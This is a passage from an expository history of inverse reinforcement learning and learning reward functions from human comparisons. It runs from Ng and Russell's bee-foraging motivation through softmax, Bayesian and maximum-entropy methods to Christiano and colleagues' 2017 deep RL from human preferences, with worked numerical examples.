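Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for the problem. Their introduction offers two reasons to study it, and the first is scientific. Researchers were using reinforcement learning to model animal and human learning, and Ng and Russell cite both behavioural and neurophysiological evidence for such models. Their two neurophysiological examples, both from 1995, are a study of foraging bees by Read Montague, Peter Dayan and colleagues and one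 of birdsong by Kenji Doya and Terrence Sejnowski.

An earlier version of the bee model, by Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, has units that respond to blue and yellow flowers. These units feed into a reinforcement neuron through adjustable connections, and the strength of each connection represents the reward the bee expects from that colour. When the bee sips nectar, the neuron's output adjusts these expectations and influences what the bee does next. The 1995 study linked this neuron to a real one in the honeybee brain. Martin Hammer had found that the real neuron could take the place of sugar in teaching a bee to respond to a smell. Montague recalls in Virginia Tech's *What can honey bee brain chemistry teach us about human learning?* (2026) that the model could in theory guide a bee from flower to flower with the same statistics as real foraging.

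Ng and Russell cite this work partly to point out a gap in it. Models of bee foraging assumed that the reward was a known, simple function of the amount of nectar. A real bee might also care about flight distance, time, wind and predators, and nobody could say in advance how much weight each should get. Ng and Russell concluded that researchers should treat the reward as unknown and estimate it from behaviour.

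Their other, practical reason was that someone building a robot may have only a rough idea of which reward would produce good behaviour, but may be able to watch an expert do the task.

This is a documented but limited link from neuroscience to reward learning. The bee and birdsong studies helped to justify the question, but the method came from elsewhere. Ng and Russell used linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, and tested their algorithms on grid worlds and a simulated car on a hill, not on animals. Engineering soon became the more prominent use. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name helicopter control as an early application that drew attention to the field. Researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform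 advanced manoeuvres.

### A reward of zero explains everything

Suppose a bee can visit a near patch with 2 units of nectar at a distance of 1, or a far patch with 3 units at a distance of 3. It always visits the near patch. We assume that the bee always takes the option with the higher reward, and that the reward is the amount of nectar times one weight, minus the distance times another. From its choices, we can then infer only that the weight on distance is at least half the weight on nectar.

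Many pairs of weights satisfy this, including zero for both. If a bee gets no reward from anything, visiting the near patch is as good as any other choice. The same argument works for any behaviour in any environment, and Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing it.

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell picked the one that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. They also preferred rewards that are zero in most states. These rules exclude the all-zero solution, but they don't guarantee a sensible one. If both of the bee's weights must lie between 0 and 1, the widest margin comes from a weight of 0 on nectar and 1 on distance. These weights describe a bee that hates flying and doesn't care about food, and they fit because staying at home is never an option in the record.

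More varied observations narrow the range of possible weights. If the far patch improves to 5 units of nectar and the bee switches to it, the weight on distance must now be between 0.5 and 1.5 times the weight on nectar, although setting both weights to zero still fits.

Sequences of actions add another ambiguity, which single choices don't have. Suppose the bee flies from its hive to a hedge and then to a clover patch, and each step of delay reduces a reward to 90% of its value. The table gives two reward functions that predict the same behaviour.

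| Action | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the hive | −1 | 8 |
| Wait at the hive | 0 | 0 |
| Fly on from the hedge to the clover | 9 | −1 |
| Wait at the hedge | 0 | −1 |

The trip is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 under function 1 and 8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 7.1 under function 2. At the hedge, flying on is worth 0.9 more than waiting one more step under both functions. Function 2 in effect gives the bee extra reward early, when it reaches the hedge, and takes that reward back when it leaves. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adjustments of this kind never change which behaviour is best.

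The two functions lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. If a strong wind blows the bee back to the hive whenever it leaves, a bee with function 1 stays at home, while a bee with function 2 keeps leaving to collect 8 points each time. This matters because people who infer a reward usually want to use it in new situations. Ng and Russell argued for learning a reward, instead of just copying the behaviour, on the grounds that a reward is the more transferable description of a task.

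Rawat and Rust report that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards up to a constant. This result assumes that the analyst already knows how the agent turns rewards into actions.

### Softmax and Bayes' rule

The all-zero reward fits because Ng and Russell's model doesn't specify how often an indifferent agent takes each action. Under a softmax choice rule, the bee should visit each patch half the time if every reward is zero.

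Suppose the bee visits the near patch 73% of the time in the original meadow, and the far patch 73% of the time after it improves. Each frequency corresponds to a reward difference of 1, which gives two equations for the two weights. Solving them gives a weight of 1 on nectar and 1 on distance, in the usual unit that sets β to 1. As with the poems, the sizes of the reward differences can be recovered only because the choices are noisy.

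*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) turned this idea into a general method. The analyst starts with a prior probability for each possible reward function. For each function, the analyst calculates Q, the value of an action including the later rewards it makes possible, and assumes that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(αQ), where α plays the role of the inverse temperature β. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of reward functions that made the observed actions likely and lowers the rest.

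If the bee visits the near patch on 7 of its first 10 trips, weights of 1 and 1 make the data about 2.2 times as probable as zero weights do. If it does so on 73 of 100 trips, the ratio is about 59,000. The posterior distribution also shows what remains uncertain. If all the trips were in the original meadow, every pair of weights along a line would fit the data equally well, and the posterior would spread along that line.

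### Where maximum entropy leads

Luce derived the softmax choice rule from an axiom, and economists derived it from random utility. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gave analysts another reason to assume it, based on the limits of the analyst's own knowledge.

Suppose a driver can take three routes to work, which cross zero, one and two toll bridges, and crosses an average of 0.42 bridges per trip. Many sets of route probabilities produce this average, such as 79% for the first route and 21% for the third, or 58% for the first and 42% for the second. Of these, Ziebart and colleagues choose the set with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, because any other choice would add an assumption that the data don't support.

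For each route i, let P(i) be its probability and f(i) its number of bridges. The analyst maximises the entropy, −Σ P(i) ln P(i), while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1 and the average of f at its observed value. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, adds one unknown constant for each requirement: c for the sum and w for the average. At the maximum, the slope with respect to each P(i) is zero:

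−ln P(i) − 1 + c + w f(i) = 0

Rearranging gives ln P(i) = w f(i) + a constant. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, gives

P(i) = exp(w f(i)) / (the sum of exp(w f) over all routes)

This is the softmax rule, with w f(i) as the reward. In the example, w is −1, so each bridge lowers the reward by one point, and the three routes have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With several features, such as distance, speed and left turns, each gets its own weight. Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood makes the model's average for each feature equal the observed average, just as fitting the Bradley–Terry model makes each option's expected wins equal its actual wins.

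Rawat and Rust describe another route to the same formula. Suppose an agent maximises its average reward plus a constant, σ, times the entropy of its choices. With rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, and σ = 1, always choosing A is worth 1.00 and choosing at random is worth 1.19. The best policy is to choose A 73% of the time, which is worth 1.31. So the softmax rule also describes an agent that values randomness. Rawat and Rust show that the entropy term equals the average of the random terms in a random utility model, in which the chooser doesn't value randomness. We can't tell from behaviour that follows the rule which account is true.

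Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on the routes of taxi drivers, describing roads with 22 features. In the results, as reproduced in lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the maximum-entropy model's predicted route matched 78.8% of the actual one on average, compared with 77.3% for a model in the style of Ramachandran and Amir and 72.4% for a model based on expected travel time. The first two models, both softmax, differ little on this measure, but the maximum-entropy model gave the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability as the other did, comparing geometric means.

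These two models apply the softmax at different points. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, two of which share their first street. One model applies the softmax at each junction and values each street by the best route it leads to. It gives the shared street a probability of 50%, so the two routes that start there get 25% each and the third gets 50%. The maximum-entropy model applies the softmax to whole routes and gives each a third. If the two routes with a common start differ only in their last block, the maximum-entropy model has the problem of the red and blue buses again, because it counts two nearly identical routes as separate options.

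Researchers have since applied the method to much more than taxi routes. According to Rawat and Rust, a team working with Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved a global measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

### How people infer each other's preferences

Cognitive scientists used the same mathematics to study whether people interpret each other's behaviour by assuming it was sensibly planned and working backwards to the goal.

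In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people short animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with three possible goals. At various points on the path, viewers rated how likely each goal was. In the model, the figure chooses its steps by a softmax rule, and the probability of each goal is updated by Bayes' rule. If only goals A and B remain possible and they are equally likely, a step that is 73% likely for a figure heading to A and 27% likely for one heading to B raises the probability of A from 50% to 73%. A second such step raises it to 88%.

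Baker and colleagues compared several versions of this model with a simpler rule based only on the figure's latest movement. In their first experiment, the version in which the figure could change its goal along the way best matched viewers' judgements. Viewers interpreted a detour as a change of mind more readily than a fixed-goal model would allow.

In *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011) studied choices between options instead of paths. Earlier experiments, mostly with children, had collected only one or two judgements from each participant, too few to distinguish between rival theories. Jern and colleagues asked each participant to sort 47 decisions made by other people according to how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular item.

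Their main model inverts the economists' multinomial logit. Suppose someone who likes comedies gets one point more from a comedy than from any other film, and someone who doesn't gets the same from every film. If we start out thinking a friend is equally likely to be either, and the friend picks a comedy over one other film, the probability that the friend likes comedies rises to 59%. If the friend picks the comedy over three other films, it rises to 66%, because an indifferent person would pick the comedy only a quarter of the time.

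According to a rival theory, people combine features of the decision, such as the number of options the friend rejected, without reasoning about the chooser. Both theories predict that rejecting more films is stronger evidence of a preference, so Jern and colleagues needed detailed rankings to distinguish between them. The rankings favoured inverse decision-making. This is evidence about how observers reason, and they could reason this way even if choosers don't follow the logit rule.

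Adam Sanborn and Thomas Griffiths relied on the choice rule more directly in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007). Statisticians often explore a complicated probability distribution with an algorithm that moves from one item to another. At each step, the algorithm proposes a new item and either moves to it or stays put, with the odds set so that it visits each item in proportion to its probability. Sanborn and Griffiths had a person choose between the current item and the proposed one instead.

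The three poems from earlier have values of 7.3, 2.7 and 1. A reader compares the current poem with another picked at random, and the one they prefer becomes the current poem. By Luce's rule, the reader prefers y to x with probability v(y) / [v(x) + v(y)]. If each poem is current with probability proportional to its value, the rate of moves from x to y is proportional to v(x)v(y) / [v(x) + v(y)]. The rate from y to x is the same, so the moves balance and the probabilities stay constant. In the long run, the three poems are current 66%, 25% and 9% of the time.

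Sanborn and Griffiths used this method to study mental categories. In one experiment, participants repeatedly chose which of two stick figures looked more like a giraffe, a horse, a cat or a dog, and the winners drifted towards the shapes people associated with each animal. The method can search a large space of shapes without anyone estimating a score for each. But it assumes Luce's rule, and the researcher has to know how strictly people follow it. If the reader of poems chose with β = 2, the long-run shares would be 87%, 12% and 2%, and a researcher who assumed β = 1 would overestimate how much the reader favours the first poem.

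### Preferences without a stored utility

Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, question whether there is a reward function to recover. They argue that existing theories of how preferences form start with options that already carry a value signal, and so assume what they should explain. In their account, a person remembers only which options were available in past situations and which were acceptable. An option's desirability is its average acceptability across remembered situations, with more weight on situations that resemble the current one.

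Suppose someone can have tea or coffee at a café, and tea or milk at home. At the café, they have found tea acceptable 30% of the time and coffee 50%. At home, they have found tea acceptable 80% of the time and milk 20%. When somebody offers them tea or coffee, they mostly recall the café. If the café gets 80% of the weight, tea scores 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%, so they prefer coffee, which scores 50%. If the offer also includes milk, both memories fit equally well and get equal weight, which raises tea's score to 55%, so they prefer tea.

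Adding milk to the options has reversed the preference between tea and coffee. This cannot happen under Luce's rule, or under any rule that favours the drink with the higher reward if each drink's reward is fixed. Srivastava and Schrater use effects of this kind to explain several patterns that behavioural economists had classified as irrational.

A defender of inferred rewards can reply that the theory still produces choice probabilities, which an analyst can summarise with scores in any one setting. Srivastava and Schrater also describe choice histories for which an ordinary ranking by utility is appropriate. One could also object that "acceptable" is a small reward under another name, since something has to make one drink acceptable and another not. Srivastava and Schrater answer that people may accept an option because it was nearest or because somebody told them to, without enjoying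 it or comparing it with anything. If they are right, the scores are still useful summaries, but there is less reason to expect them to transfer to new situations.

### Preferences and mistakes

Softmax treats every departure from the best action as random noise, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A softmax model would predict this person's behaviour well but infer that they want to smoke.

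Evans and colleagues propose including such errors in the model. Their agents can hold false beliefs. They can also discount the future hyperbolically, like the impatient monkey choosing between amounts of juice, by dividing a reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay. With k = 1 per day, such an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts as only $55. It also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, since these count as $3.44 and $3.23, but when the thirtieth day comes it will prefer the $100.

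Some of these agents foresee their own changes of mind and others don't. One agent in the paper, Alice, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, comes to a donut shop on the way and goes in. Another, Beth, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. A standard model can explain both routes only as noise, but a model with hyperbolic discounting can explain them by a shared preference for the café and different degrees of foresight. The analyst uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together.

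To check these inferences, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same behaviour. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate information and usually went to the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Other participants, without this background, more often wrote that the agent didn't know a shop was open or closed, or preferred one donut shop to the other. The model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

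In the last experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose the donut shop twice, the second time by Beth's detour, and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. With this sample size, 54% can't be distinguished from an even split, but the result does show that people don't simply assume that someone most values what they choose most often.

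These experiments measure accuracy against human judgement, because the agents in the pictures have no real preferences. In their 2018 paper *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that this dependence on human judgement is unavoidable. They separate a person into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the actions. The table lists four combinations of planner and reward function that all predict Alice's route exactly.

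| What Alice wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Lunch at the café | Plans without foreseeing temptation |
| To do exactly what she did | Plans perfectly |
| Nothing | Acts in this way whatever the reward |
| To avoid doing what she did | Always picks the worst action |

Even a complete record of what Alice would do in every situation wouldn't help, because each combination of planner and reward can match any behaviour. The softmax rule seemed to eliminate the all-zero reward only because it fixed the planner in advance. Rawat and Rust note that even with a fixed softmax planner, the logarithm of an agent's choice probabilities is always a reward function that fits its behaviour perfectly. This is the softmax version of the claim that Alice wants to do exactly what she did.

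Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest combination, as scientists usually do with theories that fit equally well, doesn't solve the problem. They measure a combination's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Describing any of the last three rows of the table takes little more than describing Alice's behaviour, so those rows are close to the simplest possible explanations. A description of the first row also has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so it is probably longer. A preference for simplicity could therefore favour the absurd explanations.

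Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs normative assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error, and that no observation of behaviour can supply them. Evans and colleagues make such an assumption when they classify hyperbolic discounting as a bias. This is reasonable, since people often regret giving in to temptation and sometimes pay to avoid it, but treating regret as a sign of what someone really wants is also a normative assumption.

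Despite this result, an analyst who accepts a few such assumptions can rule out most of the absurd combinations. The choice of assumptions has large effects. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), treating a systematic bias as random noise could be worse than ignoring the behaviour, but an analyst with a correct model of the bias could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Asking people to compare behaviours instead of demonstrating them avoids some planning errors, but the analyst must still assume something about how people's judgements relate to what they want.

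## 2005 to 2017: reward functions learned from human comparisons

People can often judge a behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate. Few could control the joints of a one-legged robot well enough to make it do a backflip, but almost anyone can say which of two attempts came closer. Between 2005 and 2017, machine-learning researchers worked out how to turn such judgements into a reward function and train an agent on it. They began with a model similar to Thurstone's.

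### Thurstone's model in machine learning

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, gave each item a hidden score f. Their choice model is the same as Thurstone's Case V, with σ as the common dispersion:

P(A over B) = Φ([f(A) − f(B)] / 1.4142σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations.

Chu and Ghahramani added a flexible way to score items that nobody has compared. Thurstone estimated a separate number for each object, and McFadden used a weighted sum of attributes. Chu and Ghahramani used a Gaussian process, which assumes that items with similar descriptions tend to have similar scores but doesn't fix the shape of the relationship between description and score. In a simple version, the correlation between two scores is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the items' descriptions. If poem A were known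 to have a score of exactly 1, the model would predict a score of 0.88 for a poem at a distance of 0.5. For a poem at a distance of 3, it would predict 0.01, close to the starting estimate of zero.

Chu and Ghahramani used no human comparisons in their tests. For the main ones, they took datasets meant for predicting numbers, such as house prices in Boston, and counted the item with the higher number as the preferred one. After training on 700 pairs of houses, the model ordered about 87% of new pairs correctly, and about 90% when it could also learn how much each attribute mattered. Because these preferences contained no noise, the tests could not show whether Thurstone's account of noise fits people.

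*DT-PBO* (2025) still presents this model, which combines a Gaussian process with normal noise. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2022) objects that a single hidden score forces all items into one ranking, and proposes a generalisation that allows cycles.

*Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) used the model to help digital artists. An artist who wants a surface to look metallic has to set several parameters whose effects interact, and may not know the right result until they see it. The program shows the artist two images of a sphere, records which one the artist prefers, updates its estimate of the artist's hidden valuation and chooses another pair. Brochu and colleagues avoided numerical ratings partly because the way people use a scale drifts over time.

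Their program looked for the best image without trying to learn the whole valuation accurately. It chose what to show next by expected improvement, the average amount by which an image would beat the best one so far, counting any shortfall as zero. If the best image so far has a score of 1, an image with a predicted score of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.01. An image with a predicted score of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1 has an expected improvement of 0.20, so the program would show the second image.

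Five people tried the program, with 50 trials for each of three ways of choosing images. They needed 8.6 choices on average to find a target among 38 materials when the program used expected improvement, and about 18 with either alternative. Each person had to pick the image that looked more like a given target, so the study tested how fast the program could search, not how well it could discover a person's own taste.

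### Comparing an agent's behaviour

In 2011 two groups of researchers applied comparisons to the behaviour of an agent, and their work grew into the field known as preference-based reinforcement learning.

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarms of small robots. An engineer may know what a swarm should do together but not what reward would make each robot contribute, and would struggle to demonstrate a single robot's part. In the paper's method, the robot tries out a policy (a rule for choosing actions), an expert ranks the result against earlier attempts, and the robot uses the rankings to pick a better policy.

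Akrour and colleagues grouped similar sensor and motor readings from the robot and described each attempt by the fraction of time the robot spent in each group. An attempt's score was a weighted sum of these fractions. The algorithm looked for small weights that would score each preferred attempt at least one point higher than the attempt it was compared with, with a penalty equal to any shortfall.

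This method has no choice probability, so the gap between two scores doesn't measure how often the expert preferred one option to the other. Whether an expert preferred A to B in 60, 73 or 95 of 100 comparisons, the total penalty would be smallest with A exactly one point ahead, ignoring the pull towards small weights. The Bradley–Terry model would give gaps of 0.4, 1.0 and 2.9 points, respectively. Akrour and colleagues needed only to know which policy to try next, so a ranking was enough.

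A programmed rule simulated the expert. In one task a simulated robot had to cross a maze, and the rule ranked higher whichever attempt came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations. It needed 140 when it searched using only the rankings, without a learned score to filter out unpromising policies.

The other 2011 paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, compared the actions available in a given situation and trained a small model for each pair of actions, without using a hidden score. Four actions require six models. Each model divides one vote between its two actions, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. The six models' outputs need not be consistent with a single set of scores.

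Their example was a simulated cancer treatment. Earlier researchers had assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death, and Cheng and colleagues objected that such a number is arbitrary. They preferred one treatment to another if the patient survived only under the first. If the patient survived under both, they preferred a treatment only if it was no more toxic than the other and left the tumour no larger. A treatment that shrank the tumour more but was more toxic counted as neither better nor worse. Luce's rule does not allow for such pairs, because it predicts a choice probability for every pair.

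The comparisons came from simulated patients, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. No random mixture of the four fixed doses produced both lower toxicity and smaller tumours than the learned policy. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) developed the approach further.

### Choosing what to ask

An expert has time for only a few dozen rankings, so it matters which demonstrations they see. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) kept track of all the sets of weights that fitted the expert's rankings so far, instead of a single best set. It then chose the next demonstration to maximise the expected quality of the best behaviour known after the expert's answer. The idea came partly from the earlier work on choosing images for artists. About two dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy for driving a simulated car out of a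 valley and for the simulated cancer treatment.

Akrour and colleagues had asked the expert to judge whole attempts. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli made each judgement easier in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), where the expert compares two short stretches of behaviour that start from the same situation. A stretch lasted ten steps in most of their tasks and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in a bicycle simulation.

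Wilson and colleagues put normal noise back into the model, but the hidden quantity was not a reward. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like it. If d is the average distance between a clip and what the target policy would have done from the same starting point, then

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = Φ([d(clip 2) − d(clip 1)] / σ)

This assumption suits an expert who knows exactly what good behaviour looks like. It doesn't hold for an expert who would be equally happy with two very different ways of riding a bicycle, because the target policy may produce only one of them.

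The expert in their experiments was again a program, and it answered according to the model's own choice rule. A good result therefore confirms that the algorithm can recover a hidden target when its assumptions hold, but provides no evidence about how people compare clips.

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used the softmax rule in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). They modeled a simulated car's reward as a weighted sum of features such as its speed and distance from other cars. Their program constructed each pair of trajectories so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. They tested it first with simulated answers and then with people.

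### Training by approval

Other researchers had people train agents by approving or disapproving of the agents' actions. In the TAMER framework, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches an agent play a game such as Tetris and sends it positive or negative signals. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action with the most positive prediction.

Knox and Stone modelled TAMER on shaping, a technique in which an animal trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. They took training methods directly from the study of animal learning, but did not draw on brain research. TAMER doesn't need a choice rule, because the trainer's signal is already a number.

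The meaning of that number can change during training. A trainer may praise a clumsy first attempt and ignore the same attempt an hour later. James MacGlashan and colleagues found in 2017 that people's feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour. Their algorithm, COACH, treats praise as a sign that an action was better than the agent's usual behaviour, rather than as a fixed amount of reward. Comparisons also reduce this problem, because a person with rising standards still applies the same standard to both clips in a pair.

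### Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

Researchers using the methods above usually either described behaviour with a modest number of features or worked on small problems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied comparisons to tasks that required large neural networks. They write that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues' 2012 and 2014 work, and that their way of collecting feedback closely follows Wilson and colleagues.

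Three processes run at the same time:

1. An agent acts in a game or simulation, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each between one and two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person picks a clip, calls a tie or says that they can't tell.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's answers. Its predictions supply the reward for the first process.

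The reward model gives a reward r to each step, from what the agent observes and does. A clip's score is the sum over its steps, and the choice probability is the softmax rule applied to those sums:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(Σr₁) / [exp(Σr₁) + exp(Σr₂)]

The sum gives every step in the clip equal weight, so the model assumes that the person doesn't care when in the clip something good happens.

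The training loss, called cross-entropy, extends the −log P penalty to cover ties. For a single comparison it is

loss = −μ₁ ln P(clip 1 over clip 2) − μ₂ ln P(clip 2 over clip 1)

If the person picks clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5, which makes the loss smallest when the clips have equal scores. "Can't tell" answers are left out of the data. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) had suggested handling ties differently, by adding categories to the choice model for "no preference" or for degrees of preference.

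### One comparison by hand

For example, a reward model might predict an average reward of 0.3 per step for one 15-step clip of a simulated robot and 0.1 for another, so the clips score 4.5 and 1.5. With a difference of 3, the softmax rule gives the first clip a 95.3% chance of being chosen. The loss is −ln 0.953 = 0.05 if the person picks the first clip and −ln 0.047 = 3.05 if they pick the second.

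Christiano and colleagues changed this rule before using it. They reasoned that people make some errors at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer, whereas under the softmax rule errors almost vanish as the difference grows. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers favour each clip, so

P(chosen) = 0.9 × P(softmax) + 0.05

For the robot clips, this gives 0.9 × 95.3% + 5% = 90.7%. The loss rises to 0.10 if the person's choice matches the model's prediction and falls to 2.38 if it doesn't.

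| Difference in score | P(better clip), softmax | P(better clip), with 10% random answers | Loss if the person picks the other clip, softmax | The same loss, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 71% | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 98% | 93% | 4.02 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% | 10.00 | 2.99 |

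The allowance caps the loss from a mistaken answer at −ln 0.05, or about 3, whereas without it the loss would grow without limit as the model becomes more confident. The effect on training is larger than it appears in the table, because training depends on the slope of the loss. When the two scores differ by 10, an answer that contradicts the model moves them together less than a thousandth as strongly as it would under the plain softmax rule. This protects the model from careless answers, but it also slows learning from correct answers when the model is confidently wrong.

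With this allowance, the choice rule in the 2017 experiments wasn't strictly Luce's, and a given frequency implies a different difference in reward. A clip that wins 73% of the time leads by 1.13 points instead of 1, and no finite lead can produce a win rate above 95%. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, the model predicts that A beats C 86% of the time, compared with 88% under Bradley–Terry.

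Psychologists who study perception often make the same correction and call the share of random answers the lapse rate. Christiano and colleagues don't cite a source for their correction. *Interactive Robot Education*, an earlier paper by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, also dealt with rankings that were wrong because the expert made a mistake or lost interest.

### Several reward models at once

Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised predictions. They also used the models to choose which pairs of clips to show people. The system drew about ten times as many pairs as it needed, used each model to predict which clip the person would prefer, and showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The team called this method a crude approximation and found that in some tasks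 it did worse than picking pairs at random.

Christiano and colleagues had to normalise the predicted rewards because comparisons don't determine the zero point or the unit of reward. They shifted the average to zero and fixed the spread. The zero point can matter more here than it did for poems. Both clips in a pair are equally long, so adding 1 to the reward of every step doesn't change any prediction. But if an agent could make an episode last longer, it would earn another point for each extra step and might learn to stall. The experiments avoided this because they had no variable-length episodes. The team had removed those for a different reason, which was that ending an episode when the robot falls over would give the agent information about its task that should have come only from the person.

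### What people's comparisons achieved

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which was hidden from the agent, so the team could measure how well the agent did. Contractors read a short description of each task and then answered several hundred to several thousand questions, taking three to five seconds on each. The experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For comparison, the team also trained agents on answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

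On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from the program, they did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for steps that usually lead to success. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were more useful. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn.

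On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, the results were more mixed. Human answers worked about as well as the same number of answers from the program, or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer answers from the program. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained by people did better than the same algorithm with the true reward. Learning to pass other cars by random exploration is hard, and people gave the agent credit for getting closer to the other cars. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

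Each result from human feedback came from a single run, while the other results were averages of three or five runs, so small differences between the two kinds of result mean little. A team member supplied the feedback for two of the robotics tasks because time was short.

The more ambitious tests started without a reward function. The researchers trained a one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. With 800 comparisons they taught another robot to move forward on one leg, and with about 1,300 they taught the Enduro agent to drive level with other cars. The only evidence of success is their descriptions and videos, since there was no true reward to measure.

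Other tests removed one part of the method at a time. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent later reached situations that the reward model had not been trained on. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score, so rallies went on endlessly. In the robotics tasks, reaching the same result with single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons, and predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting numerical scores.

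These experiments made the method practical. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and the team estimated that labour for an Atari run would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. From 2019, researchers applied the method to language models, with people comparing texts instead of clips.

### Why success doesn't confirm the choice rule

The program that answered questions in these experiments always chose the clip with the higher true reward or called a tie, so its answers didn't follow the softmax rule. Agents trained on those answers still learned well.

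Answers that never waver can reveal more about clips than about poems, where they reveal only the order, because the clips share parts and the poems don't. If a clip with one goal and one fall always beats a clip with neither, a goal must add more reward than a fall takes away. If a clip with one goal and two falls always loses to the clip with neither, a goal must add less than two falls take away. Many such comparisons can determine the relative sizes of the rewards even if the answers contain no noise. A reward model can therefore train a good agent even when its choice rule describes the answers badly, so the 2017 results are weak evidence that people follow Luce's rule.

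The researchers asked contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and gave them a guide to what counted as better. For one robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. For the space-shooting game BeamRider, hitting enemy ships was good and getting hit was very bad. The reward inferred in these tasks was therefore mostly the researchers' goal, as the contractors understood it. A pooled score is easier to interpret when everyone applies the same written standard than when each person answers according to taste.

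### What the papers cite

These papers' references provide a direct test of the claim that learning from preferences began in cognitive neuroscience.

Chu and Ghahramani's 2005 paper cites no neuroscience, although they worked at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London, whose director at the time was Peter Dayan, one of the researchers behind the model of foraging bees. They also cite no psychology, not even Thurstone, and they introduce their version of his formula as a new likelihood function. Their references are mostly to machine learning.

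Two years later, Brochu and colleagues supplied the missing history. They call the formula the Thurstone–Mosteller law of comparative judgement, named partly after the statistician Frederick Mosteller, and give the Bradley–Terry model as the logistic alternative. They also cite McFadden's Nobel lecture and the Elo system.

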